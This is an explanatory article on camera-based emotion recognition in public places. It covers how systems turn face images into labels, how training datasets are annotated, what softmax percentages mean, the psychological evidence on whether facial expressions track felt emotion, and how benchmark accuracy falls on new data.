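# Emotion Readouts from Facial Expression in Public Places: Their Accuracy and How People Contest Them

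## What is an emotion readout, and how does a camera produce one?

An emotion readout is the label or score that a computer system gives for a person's emotion, such as "happy" or "82% surprised". The most common design uses a camera image of the face, though some systems use voice or text. Companies sell the technology, usually as "emotion AI", for advertising, recruitment, education and mental health care. Georgia Tech (2025) cites a projection that the market will grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $7 billion by 2029.

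Suppose a shop has a camera above an advertising screen. A woman stops in front of the screen to read a price tag. The print is small, so she lowers her brows and presses her lips together while she works out the price per kilo, and the system labels her "frustrated".

That word could refer to any of three things. Her *facial expression* is the visible configuration of her face, the lowered brows and pressed lips, whatever caused it. Her *perceived emotion* is the emotion onlookers would attribute to that face; one might see annoyance and another concentration. Her *felt emotion* is what she is experiencing, which other people usually learn only if she tells them. These three can differ. For example, Georgia Tech's announcement includes a close-up of a footballer who appears angry, next to the wider photograph, which shows him and a teammate celebrating. Psychologists dispute how often such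 differences occur, but any description of what the software does has to distinguish the three.

### From camera frame to label

*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free research toolkit whose stages resemble the generic workflow in *A Survey on Facial Expression Recognition of Static and Dynamic Emotions* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2024). Before it estimates emotion, the software has to locate the face and its features. A detector scans the frame and returns a rectangle around each possible face, with a score for how likely it is to be one. Another network then places landmarks, fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. (The two datasets that Hu and colleagues use mark 68 and 98 landmarks per face.) Systems commonly use these points to turn and scale every face to the same position, so that a tilted head is not mistaken for a change of expression.

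The next stage describes the face, for example with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed in the 1970s. FACS breaks visible movement into numbered action units. *CalliFACS*, an adaptation of the system for marmosets, gives the example of action unit 1, in which part of the forehead muscle raises the inner end of the eyebrows. Action unit 4 is the lowering of the brows. Coders grade each unit from A (a trace) to E (extreme) and ignore muscle activity too faint to see. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of consumer studies, notes that FACS itself contains no emotion words. Getting from movements to emotions requires a second table, such as EMFACS, which treats raised cheeks together with raised lip corners as a sign of happiness. For the woman in the shop, a FACS coder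 would record the lowered brows and pressed lips but no emotion.

*Labels and Emotions*, Campolo's history of how emotion research met machine learning, reports Ekman's 1992 estimate that coding one minute of facial movement by hand takes an hour, after about 100 hours of training. Software can now detect action units automatically, but many systems don't use them to assign the emotion label. They use learned features instead, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image and that mean nothing individually to a human reader. OpenFace 3.0 joins its landmarks and learned features into one description of the face, then sends that description to separate modules for action units and emotions. The toolkit can therefore output "brows lowered" and "anger" for the same face without using the first to determine the second.

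The emotion module is a single final layer that computes one score for each of eight emotions. In the simplest setup, it scores every frame separately, which can make the label flicker. MorphCast, a company whose emotion software runs in web browsers, analyses about 10 frames a second on a phone and up to 30 on a desktop computer, and by default it smooths the results over time. Smoothing removes jitter but not errors that persist across frames. Gratch, in *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*, gives the example of someone saying "cheese". In a single frame the mouth looks exactly as it does in a smile, so averaging over many frames of talking can mean averaging over many apparent smiles. Some newer models analyse a short clip at once. Those in *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit released in November 2026, use two seconds of video, which gives them a chance to pick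 up movement as well as shape.

The last step is to display the result. Georgia Tech's demonstration screen showed one researcher's face with 82.35% surprise, 11.42% disgust, 6.1% neutral and 0.13% happy. A shop display is more likely to show only the highest-scoring emotion.

Landmarks and action units describe facial expression. The classifier uses them to predict perceived emotion, because it learns from labels that record what emotion people saw in a face. No stage measures felt emotion, although "frustrated" ordinarily describes how a person feels.

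### Six categories or two scales

The list of possible answers draws on the work of Ekman, who argued that a small number of emotions have distinctive facial expressions in all cultures. The usual list has six: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Campolo describes the experiment behind much of this work. In 1969 Ekman and colleagues started from 3,000 posed photographs, picked out those they judged to show a single pure emotion, and asked people in several countries, including Papua New Guinea, to match each picture to one of six words. Critics have since objected to the posing and to the short list of permitted answers. The design was convenient for computer scientists because it already had the form of a machine-learning task, with a photograph as the input and one word from a short list as the output.

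Many systems add "neutral" and "contempt" to the list, and Amazon's face-analysis service adds "calm" and "confused", but the list is still fixed and still has gaps. AffectNet, a collection of about a million web photographs that developers still use for training, had an extra category called "None" for faces that looked sleepy, bored, confused or focused. The eight-way classifier in OpenFace 3.0 has no such category, so it must assign one of its eight labels to a shopper concentrating on a price tag, and the closest is "neutral".

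The main alternative to categories is a pair of continuous scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from sleepy or calm to alert or agitated. The psychologist James Russell arranged emotion words in a circle on these two axes, with excitement at high arousal and positive valence, and sadness at low arousal and negative valence. The scales can record small differences, as well as mixed states that no single word describes. However, according to *The Confrustion Constellation*, a paper on confusion and frustration, emotions on the circle blend into one another, and only the four quadrants have definite boundaries.

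Software usually produces the label "frustrated" by this second route. MorphCast's basic emotion module has seven outputs (Ekman's six emotions and neutral), which don't include frustration. That label appears in the valence and arousal module, which also returns scores for a list of 38 words and a longer list of 98, from "adventurous" to "worried". In effect, the software places the face at a point on the circle and labels it with the surrounding words. The module's documentation describes positive arousal as "engagement", so this software's engagement score is an arousal score.

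MorphCast's *A guide to interpret data generated by Emotion AI* defines "frustrated" as "feeling or expressing distress and annoyance" that comes from being unable to change or achieve something. The label can therefore refer to either a felt emotion or a facial expression. The definition also includes a cause, a blocked goal, but two coordinates computed from a face don't show whether anything was blocking the woman with the price tag.

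### Who writes the labels

A classifier learns by having its errors corrected. Campolo retells an early explanation of this process from a 1992 report to the US National Science Foundation on a meeting of emotion and computer vision researchers. In that explanation, developers feed the 900 brightness values of a 30-by-30-pixel face image into a network with random settings, compare the output with the right answer, adjust every setting slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. The right answers are the *ground truth*, the labels developers use to score the output as right or wrong, and the network learns to reproduce whatever they record.

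In some datasets the people shown are actors, so the labels record the emotion each actor was portraying, which may not be what the actor felt. JAFFE, an early and widely used dataset, consists of 213 pictures of ten Japanese women posing expressions on request, and several video collections are made up of clips from films and television series.

More often the answers come from people judging photographs of strangers. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) collected the million images in *AffectNet* by entering 1,250 emotion-related search terms, such as "furious young lady", into three search engines in six languages. Twelve trained annotators then labelled 450,000 of the faces from the picture alone. Most pictures got only one annotator, to save time and money, but two people independently labelled 36,000 of them as a check on consistency. The two chose the same category for 60.7% of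 these pictures. Agreement was highest for happy faces, at about 80%, and lowest for the "None" group, at under 10%. On the two scales, the pairs agreed more about valence (a correlation of 0.82) than about arousal (0.57), and *Label quality in AffectNet* (2021), a later re-labelling by crowd workers, found the same pattern.

The double-labelled pictures became the test set. When the two annotators disagreed and one had picked the emotion in the original search term, the team used that label. For the remaining disagreements, about 28% of all the double-labelled pictures, the team chose one of the two labels at random.

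Expert annotators also disagree. For *EMONET-FACE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) hired 13 people with psychology degrees to rate 2,500 faces on 40 emotions, with four ratings per face. Agreement averaged 0.19 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Elation reached 0.58, while interest and concentration came out slightly below zero. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous faces rather than careless raters, which seems right. Image generators produced all of the faces, so the labels can only record perceived emotion, not felt emotion. A model can still reach what the team calls human-expert-level performance on them.

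Product descriptions often present observers' judgments of a face as the person's feelings. Gratch notes that Affectiva, a well-known vendor, advertised that it could tell clients how their customers feel, although according to its own documentation the algorithm imitates what observers would say the face shows. Research toolkits do this more subtly. Wu and colleagues classify expression categories as "observable" behaviour and valence and arousal as "psychological states", but they use AffectNet for both, and its annotators assigned both kinds of label from the same photographs.

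One remedy is to have the person depicted label the image or clip on the spot, as Montag, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Emotion Labeling Problem in Affective Computing Research*. They concede that some people have poor insight into their own states. The method also costs far more than showing web photographs to annotators, because every image needs a cooperative subject. That is probably much of the reason perceived emotion remains the usual target.

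### What "84%" means

The percentages come from a short piece of arithmetic called *softmax*, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 100%. Suppose the final layer gives the woman in the shop a score of 3 for "frustrated", 1 for "neutral" and 0 for "happy". Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

- frustrated: e³ ≈ 20.09, and 20.09 / 23.80 ≈ 84%
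- neutral: e¹ ≈ 2.72, and 2.72 / 23.80 ≈ 11%
- happy: e⁰ = 1, and 1 / 23.80 ≈ 4%

(The missing 1% is rounding.)

The 84% shows how frustration scored relative to the other labels. It doesn't measure how frustrated she is. AffectNet's annotators were told to ignore intensity when they chose a category. Mild irritation on a very legible face can therefore score 99%, far above the 2% that rage can score behind a composed face.

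Even the more careful reading, that there is an 84% chance she is frustrated, needs a test that is not part of softmax. One could collect many people who received a score of 84%, ask them what they felt, and see whether about 84 in 100 say frustration. The percentage can also change for reasons unrelated to the person. If the developer adds a fourth label, "concentrating", and it scores 2, "frustrated" drops from 84% to 64% with no change in her face. If all three original scores are 10 points lower because the face resembles none of the training examples very much, the result is still 84%, since only the differences between scores count.

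Training choices also affect the percentages. Hu and colleagues give rare emotions extra weight so that the network does not simply label every face "happy". On AffectNet's overall counts, with 146,198 happy faces and 5,135 contemptuous ones, a scheme of that kind makes each contemptuous face count about 28 times as much as a happy one. This is a sensible way to help a classifier detect contempt, but it pulls the percentages away from how often each label occurs. Developers can correct the scores afterwards against fresh data. But if those data have the same sort of labels, the corrected 84% is the chance that an annotator looking at her photograph would pick "frustrated".

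The score is still somewhat useful, because a high one normally means that the face resembles training faces that people gave that label. Gratch thinks the term "affect recognition" oversells these products, but also argues that expressions carry useful information even when they have no link to feeling. AWS's *Emotion*, a page in the developer reference for Amazon's face-analysis service, warns that the prediction is "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state" and that someone pretending to look sad may not be sad. But the same page defines the accompanying score, from 0 to 100, as the "level of confidence in the determination".

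### Reading a face without knowing whose it is

Emotion recognition is a different task from identifying someone by face. Identification compares two images and estimates whether they show the same person, which Amazon sells as a separate function in *Amazon Rekognition Image*. An emotion readout doesn't need a name, a reference photograph or a database of known people. The shop screen can label the woman frustrated without identifying her, and a system that identified her perfectly could still be wrong about her mood. The two tasks are easy to confuse because they share technology. OpenFace 3.0 uses features from a network first trained to tell people apart, and Georgia Tech describes its demonstration system as using facial recognition, the technology that unlocks phones.

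The woman also did not choose to be read, unlike most people who try such a system. Participants in Georgia Tech's workshops came to see their own readouts, and someone who opens a web page running MorphCast's software is asked for camera access. If anyone approved the camera in the shop, it was the shopkeeper. *Public settings* are places such as shops, stations, streets and the pavement in front of an advertising screen, where a system reads people in passing and they have not chosen it. The woman may never look up at the label, and if she does, the screen gives her no way to reply that she was only doing the sums.

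## How closely does a face track what a person feels?

The woman in the shop had lowered her brows and pressed her lips together, and the screen labelled her "frustrated". For the label to be right about her feelings as well as her face, such movements have to be good evidence of frustration. Psychologists have tested such links for decades, usually by prompting an emotion in people and recording their faces. Their findings limit what any face-reading software can achieve, because even a camera that captured every muscle movement without error could get no more information about feeling than the movements contain.

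Most of this research concerns Ekman's six emotions. Frustration isn't one of them, so the closest well-studied emotion is anger, whose supposed expression is a scowl.

### What the inference needs

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), five scientists from different theoretical traditions, reviewed this research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They set four tests for what they call the common view, that each of the six emotions has a distinctive facial configuration from which other people can tell what someone feels.

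*Reliability* is how often people who feel an emotion make the expression, such as the share of angry people who scowl. *Specificity* is how rarely people make the expression without feeling the emotion, such as the share of non-angry people who don't scowl. The third test, *generalizability*, is whether both results hold in other studies, situations and cultures. The fourth, *validity*, requires independent evidence that the person was in the emotional state.

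Anyone who looks at a scowl and concludes "angry" is reasoning backwards, from the expression to the emotion, and reliability alone can't support that step. Suppose a room holds 100 angry people and 100 people who are not angry, and 30 of the angry ones scowl. If only 3 of the others scowl, then 30 of the 33 scowling people are angry, or 91%. The scowl is an excellent clue, although it misses 70 angry people. But if 30 of the others are also scowling, because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes, a scowling person is no more likely to be angry than anyone else in the room. The reliability is 30% in both cases. (With fewer angry people in the room, as in most shops, the clue would be weaker in the first case too.)

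Barrett and colleagues adapted their cut-offs from a scale that Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner proposed in 1999. Rates of 70% to 90% count as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. Haidt and Keltner devised the scale for a different kind of study, in which people put emotion words to photographs, but both were sympathetic to the common view.

### How often the expected face appears

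In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip or stage an event that should provoke an emotion, ask them what they felt, and code their facial movements from video. Barrett and colleagues report a 2018 summary of 76 such studies, with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted expression in 22% of emotional episodes. The averages for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%, so on average people scowled in at most about a third of the episodes in which they were angry. In an earlier, smaller version of the same analysis, every emotion except fear produced its predicted expression more often than chance would.

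Studies outside the laboratory give similar results. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which lifts the lips, raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which many people take as the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in the first study, all of them while interacting with someone, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Engaging with the audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did.

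Specificity is harder to assess because most studies don't report how often the same face appears without the emotion. Barrett and colleagues list it as "unknown" for spontaneous expressions, in and outside the laboratory. One failure they describe is that people can produce Duchenne smiles on purpose when they are not happy. They conclude that facial configurations are neither reliable nor specific enough to justify inferring what a person feels, but they also stress that facial movements convey plenty of social information.

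People make the expected faces much more consistently when researchers ask them to pose. Students in several countries produced the expected anger face with moderate to strong consistency when given a sentence such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it". Barrett and colleagues suspect that posed faces show what people believe about expressions, and that the common view has shaped those beliefs. This matters for software because some of its training data consist of posed faces.

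In 2021 two Spanish psychologists, who had also carried out the 2018 summary, published a fuller analysis. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, ran three meta-analyses, each of which pools the results of many studies into one average:

| What they measured | Average |
|---|---|
| Co-occurrence of the emotion and the full predicted expression, coded with FACS | .13 |
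| Co-occurrence when partial expressions and other coding systems also count | .23 |
| Correlation between intensity of reported emotion and intensity of expression | .30 |

The link was closest for disgust and loosest for surprise, and results varied considerably between samples.

Barrett and colleagues describe the 2018 figure of .13 as the proportion of emotional events in which the configuration appeared, so the full expression turned up in about 13 of every 100 cases. It isn't a correlation, and it doesn't mean that someone reading faces would be right 13% of the time. Researchers in this field normally express co-occurrence as a share. *Emotion–Expression Coherence* (Reisenzein and colleagues, 2013), an earlier review of laboratory experiments, used the percentage of participants who showed the expression, or a component of it, when the emotion was present. The .13 measures reliability,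 which doesn't by itself determine how likely a person with that face is to have the emotion, as the room of 200 people illustrates.

Counting partial expressions raises the figure from .13 to .23, but it also catches more people who don't feel the emotion. One standard description of the full anger face has four parts: lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened lower eyelids and tightened lips. The woman's lowered brows and pressed lips both appear in published lists of anger movements, so a coder who accepts any part of the expression could count her as showing partial anger over the price of a packet of rice.

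### A large effect and a weak clue

Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal". In a reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) used the same numbers to argue that the association is substantial. They point out that it is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects found in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. The first comparison fits the correlation of .30, since a much-cited 2003 survey put the average effect in social psychology at about .21.

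Witkower and colleagues also objected to some of the exclusions. Durán and Fernández-Dols had left studies of "amusement" out of their main analysis of happiness, although people would be especially expected to smile when amused. They had also left out intraindividual designs, which measure the same person many times to test whether their face moves more when the feeling is stronger. Witkower and colleagues argue that a more comprehensive set of studies would have produced larger effects.

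The objection about amusement seems fair for a test of the theory, though addressing it would help mainly with smiles. The objection about intraindividual designs matters less for cameras in public places. Some people have lively faces and others barely move theirs, and comparing people mixes these lasting differences with differences in feeling. Intraindividual designs avoid this by following one person over time. A system that monitored the same driver every day might benefit from this approach, but a shop camera records a stranger for a few seconds and has no record of how her face usually looks, so the comparison between people is the relevant one.

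Much of the remaining disagreement is over what "reliably" means. Witkower and colleagues use it to mean that the association between emotion and expression is real and appears consistently across studies, which the evidence supports. Durán and Fernández-Dols use it to mean that people who feel an emotion usually show the matching expression, and the evidence supports their view that they don't. A correlation can be large by the standards of psychology, where most behaviour has many causes, and still be of little use for judging one person.

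A short calculation shows how little. Suppose that intensity of feeling and intensity of expression both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and have a correlation of *r*. Then the chance that someone with an above-median expression also has an above-median feeling is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

With *r* = .30, arcsin(*r*) is about 0.305, and the result is 0.5 + 0.097, or about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Being right 90% of the time on this simple question would require a correlation of about .95.

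A stronger expression is a better clue, but not by as much as one might hope. Under the same assumptions, a face in the most expressive tenth belongs to a person with above-median feeling about 71% of the time. It belongs to a person in the top tenth for feeling about 22% of the time. That is more than double the 10% that chance would give, so Witkower and colleagues have good reason to call the association substantial. It also means that a system that picked out the most expressive tenth of faces as the people with the strongest feelings would be wrong about nearly four in five of them. (Real data are less tidy than bell curves, because many people show no expression at all, so these percentages are only a guide.)

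A correlation too weak to justify labelling one shopper can still support a comparison between the averages of large groups. Suppose one advertisement amuses viewers more than another by half a standard deviation, a moderate difference. With a correlation of .30 between feeling and expression, the expected difference in their expressions is 0.15 standard deviations. That is far too small to notice in one viewer, but an experiment with about 700 viewers per advertisement would usually detect it. A company making this comparison would have to assume that nothing else about the two advertisements affected people's faces.

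### Actors and 604 scenarios

One weakness of the laboratory studies is that a film clip in a university room may provoke only a mild and fairly standard emotion. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, including Barrett, tried to avoid this problem in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) by studying people whose job is to portray emotion convincingly. They used 604 photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given well-known actors detailed situations to play. In one situation, a motorcyclist walks out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his Harley.

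The team assessed the scenarios and the faces separately. 839 people read the scenarios without seeing the photographs and rated how strongly each would evoke 13 emotions. The team classified each scenario by its highest-rated emotion, which put 128 under anger. Three experts then coded the actors' faces in FACS by hand, because the team's certified coders had found that software systematically miscoded some action units.

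The researchers compared each face with the predicted expression by doubling the number of action units the two shared and dividing by the sum of their action unit counts. Suppose the predicted anger face has action units 4, 5, 7 and 23, and an actor shows 4, 7 and 24. They share two, so the score is (2 × 2) / (4 + 3), or 0.57, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Only fear, happiness and surprise reached even moderate reliability and specificity.

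Le Mau and colleagues also used an algorithm to group scenarios with similar ratings across all 13 emotions, instead of assigning each scenario to a single emotion. Of the 34 groups whose faces were at least moderately alike, one resembled a predicted expression (fear) and another a blend of fear and surprise. One group of smiling faces came from scenarios that readers had rated as evoking happiness, interest, pride or surprise. Faces were more consistent within many of the new groups than within the traditional emotion categories, but this is weak evidence that the new groups are better categories, because ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained only two to four photographs.

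The study is good evidence that skilled actors don't use one face per emotion when they want to be believed. It is weaker evidence about what people's faces do when they feel angry, because the actors were portraying emotions and nobody recorded what they felt. The photographs were also made for a book, so the photographer had a reason to prefer varied expressions to 128 similar ones. Some scenarios call for several emotions at once, such as the one in which a woman confronts the lover who rejected her as he leaves a restaurant with his wife. Assigning each scenario to a single category makes the faces within that category look more varied than they would if the situations were simpler.

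Another 842 people rated the emotion in the faces alone, and 845 rated the faces together with their scenarios. The emotion people saw in a face depended on the scenario it came with. Someone who knew that the woman in the shop was working out a price per kilo would probably see concentration, but the camera doesn't have that information.

### The case for basic emotions

Basic emotion theory, which Ekman did most to develop, holds that a small set of emotions evolved as separate responses to recurring problems such as danger or loss, and that each has its own characteristic signals. *The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025), an overview by a literary scholar who takes neither side for most of the book, describes the theory's wide support. In a survey that Ekman published in 2016, 88% of emotion researchers agreed that there is compelling evidence for universals in "any aspect of emotion".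 This shows that universality is a mainstream position, but the statement they agreed with is much broader than the claim that anger has a characteristic facial expression.

The theory has also changed. Keltner and Cordaro, in a published *Debate* with two critics, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They now look for signals in the voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body, and in how an expression unfolds over time. Barrett and colleagues quote them as writing that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of muscle movements and every experience of an emotion. In this version of the theory, the face is only one part of the signal, and a camera that uses only the face leaves out the rest. A modest correlation for the face alone is therefore roughly what one should expect.

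The traditional evidence that faces show feelings is that people around the world agree about what faces mean. Barrett and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. Average agreement ran from 58% to 93%, depending on the emotion and on whether the face came from the viewer's own culture. But these experiments measured what emotion viewers perceived, not what the person felt. About 95% of the studies used posed faces, and nearly all had people choose from a short list of words. When researchers offered other options, people described scowling faces as "determined" or "puzzled". One team used the same multiple-choice method and got people to agree about invented emotions with made-up expressions.

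Agreement also falls in small, remote societies when people can answer more freely. The Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea consistently take the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly the expression of fear, as a threat to attack. Among 27 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who had little contact with other cultures, only 12 reliably matched that face to a story about fear. Barrett and colleagues could find no study that had measured what people in such societies do with their own faces when they feel an emotion.

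Ordinary videos provide more impressive evidence. Alan Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to look for 16 types of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. According to the abstract, which Bownds (2020) quotes on a science blog, each type of expression had its own set of contexts, such as weddings, fireworks or sporting competitions, and 70% of that pattern was the same across 12 world regions. The sample is far larger than a laboratory could collect, and nobody asked the people in the videos to pose one of six emotions. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that expressions are arbitrary local customs.

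The study doesn't settle how well a face tracks a feeling, because it linked expressions to situations and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. Wedding guests may smile because they are happy, because people smile at each other at weddings, or both. The findings on judo winners suggest that whether people smile depends a good deal on who they are with. The 70% measures how similar the regions were, not the share of expressions that reveal an emotion.

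In Barrett's alternative, the theory of constructed emotion, anger is a category of varied episodes that the brain assembles from more general ingredients to suit the occasion, so there is no standard anger face. A person who wants to get past an obstacle might scowl at one opponent, laugh at another and give a third a stony look, and all three would be expressions of anger. Basic emotion theorists can accept that all three happen, but they consider the scowl the core expression and think the other two need a separate explanation.

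### When people hide what they feel

The main explanation they offer is the *display rule*, a social convention about which emotions to show and to whom. Such rules do exist. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole in which preschool children received a beautifully wrapped present that turned out to be something like a pair of broken sunglasses. The children smiled at the adult who gave it to them and thanked her, but many kept their eyes down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the gift.

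Display rules and feelings too weak to move the face could therefore each explain some of the missing expressions. Reisenzein and colleagues considered both explanations and concluded that neither seems to explain the gaps found in laboratory experiments. Barrett and colleagues likewise think the variation goes well beyond what display rules could produce.

Measurement error is another possible reason, and a better one than critics of the theory sometimes acknowledge. Self-reports and expression scores both contain random error, which makes the correlation between feelings and expressions look weaker than it is. Suppose that error accounts for 30% of the variation in the self-reports and 20% of the variation in the expression scores. The correlation between the actual feelings and expressions would then be about .40 instead of .30. That would raise the 60% in the calculation above to 63%.

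These arguments can defend basic emotion theory, but they do little to show that a shop camera can label emotions accurately. Whichever theory is correct, the camera can only use the expression a person shows. If a display rule stops an angry customer from scowling, the theory can still be right, but the camera will mislabel the customer. The same problem arises with mild feelings, which may not show clearly on the face and are presumably the usual kind in a queue at the till.

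### How anyone knows what the person felt

All of these figures depend on establishing the emotion independently of the face, and there is no physical test for it. Barrett and colleagues report that skin conductance, a measure of sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and that patterns of brain activity which distinguish emotions in one study don't replicate in the next. Researchers mostly ask people what they feel, or assume that a particular event produced a particular feeling. In that sense even the best studies measure agreement between a face and someone's judgment. People can find it hard to put a feeling into words, and they can have an emotion without noticing it.

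In 2005, an emotion-recognition program scored the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry (*AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?*, Northeastern Global News, 2026). Nobody can check those figures, or those of a more powerful program, against what the sitter felt.

Researchers who study how people produce expressions have recently been distinguishing more sharply between an emotion and the experience of it. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of new papers on the subject. One of these, a review of 49 neuroscience articles, concludes that emotional experience and expression are at least partly separable, and that control systems in the front of the brain affect how much of a feeling reaches the face. Nikolic and colleagues still think expressions give observers important information about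 a person's inner state, but they reject the idea that an expression is a direct readout of it.

In another of the papers, Ralph Adolphs, one of Barrett's co-authors in 2019, goes further and proposes that expressions are largely independent of conscious experience. He treats an emotion as a brain state that combines many signals and then produces many responses, including facial movements. This view appeals to biologists because they can attribute emotions to animals and infants without having to decide what they consciously feel. On this view, the face of an adult who can speak could also reflect an emotional state that the person doesn't consciously feel. A self-report and a facial expression could then differ without either being a mistake, but a readout that used the expression to describe the person's experience would still be wrong.

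## How accurate are the systems, and accurate about what?

*I Didn't Know I Looked Angry* (Kaur, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) used an emotion detector with a reported accuracy of about 87% to study office workers. The detector's developers had trained it on photographs labelled by crowd workers. Its output matched the office workers' diary entries only 35.4% of the time, even though the researchers compared only whether the feeling was positive, negative or neutral.

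Both figures can be correct, because they measure accuracy against different ground truths. For software that reads faces, the ground truth can be the emotion a researcher asked an actor to pose, the label observers chose for the face, or the emotion the person reports feeling. An onlooker might find the shop screen's label, "frustrated", roughly right even if the woman says she didn't feel that way.

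### Posed faces and unposed ones

Posed faces are the easiest test, because an actor asked to look disgusted aims for a face that others will recognise. Many databases of posed faces contain only still pictures at peak intensity. *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026) reports that some software had already matched human accuracy on such material, citing a 2020 comparison of eight commercial products.

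The 2026 study, from University College London, tested the commercial package AFFDEX on people who were not posing. The team drew 250 video clips from five public databases, 50 each for happiness, sadness, fear, disgust and surprise, with equal numbers of men and women. They left out anger because the databases had too few clips of it. Most of the people in the clips were watching films that researchers had picked to provoke an emotion. AFFDEX scored every frame, and the team averaged each emotion's scores over the clip and took the emotion with the highest average as the software's classification.

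AFFDEX classified 34.4% of the clips correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing among five emotions. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Emotion | Clips labelled correctly, out of 50 | Times AFFDEX gave this label | Share of those labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 47 | 132 | 36% |
| Surprise | 12 | 33 | 36% |
| Disgust | 12 | 41 | 29% |
| Fear | 8 | 22 | 36% |
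| Sadness | 7 | 10 | 70% |

AFFDEX labeled more than half of the clips happy, and nearly two-thirds of those labels were wrong. It correctly labeled 39 of the 200 clips showing the other four emotions. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the software detects 94% of happy people, but a customer who believed a "happy" label in this test would usually have been wrong.

The team also estimated how much each action unit contributed to each score. Raised lip corners made up 74% of the total weight for happiness, so almost any smile or grimace that lifted them could count as happiness. Lowered brows had the largest effect on the sadness score. The woman's brows would therefore raise her sadness score in AFFDEX, although another product labelled her "frustrated".

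AFFDEX probably made these errors because most of the faces didn't look like the textbook expressions. The closer a face was to the textbook version, the more often AFFDEX got it right. Training on posed faces is a less likely explanation, because AFFDEX's developers trained it on a large collection of spontaneous reactions to videos.

The test has weaknesses that probably make AFFDEX look worse than it is. The labels mostly reflect the emotion that the film or task was meant to provoke, rather than one that people were told to pose or said they felt. If someone laughed at a disgusting film because it amused them, "happiness" was a fair answer, but the scoring counted it as an error. Some clips lasted two minutes, and averaging over that long can hide a two-second expression of fear. The team also used version 1.0 of the software, which has a successor.

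### Labels from observers

Most current benchmarks test whether software gives a photograph the same label that people gave it. Besides AffectNet, the most common test is RAF-DB, a set of about 30,000 web images. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) lists RAF-DB's labels as crowdsourced. In FERPlus, another popular set, ten crowd workers labelled each small greyscale face.

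Accuracy depends heavily on the set of pictures used. *ExpressNet-MoE* (2025) reports that its new model scored 84.3% on RAF-DB, 74.8% on the seven-emotion version of AffectNet and 64.7% on FER-2013, the older collection from which FERPlus derives. Happy faces were the easiest to classify in every set.

A score of 75% on AffectNet is better than it sounds, because about 28% of the double-labelled pictures have a label picked at random from two annotators' differing answers. Even a model that predicted both answers perfectly would match only half of those labels on average, so the highest score it could expect is about 86%. Some of the errors counted against a model on AffectNet are therefore errors in the labels.

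Overall accuracy can also hide poor results on rare emotions. If 70 of 100 test faces are happy, a program that always answers "happy" is 70% accurate but never detects any other emotion. Researchers guard against this with the *macro F1 score*. For each emotion, F1 combines the share of that emotion's faces that the model finds with the share of the model's labels for that emotion that are correct. The macro score averages these results, giving each emotion equal weight. *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat, 2026) reports that POSTER++, a leading model, had an accuracy of 73% on the ExpW dataset but a macro F1 of only 0.50.

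### New pictures, lower scores

Benchmarks usually hold back part of a dataset for testing, so the test pictures come from the same sources as the training pictures and follow the same labelling habits. A shop's customers don't. Jamróz and colleagues measured how much this matters by training three leading models on each of three datasets and testing every version on all three. These are the accuracies for POSTER++:

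| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

In each column, the version trained on that dataset did best. The version that scored 92% on RAF-DB was right about only half of the pictures in the other two datasets. Averaged over all three versions, accuracy fell from 71% on the datasets they were trained on to 53% on the others.

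Part of this drop comes from inconsistent labels. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that the typical face for a given emotion differs between datasets because each team labelled its pictures by its own conventions. If one team's annotators call a wide-eyed face "surprise" and another's call it "fear", no model can match both sets of labels. The datasets also differ in where their pictures came from. *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that AffectNet's creators searched in six languages, while RAF-DB's used only English keywords on one photo site.

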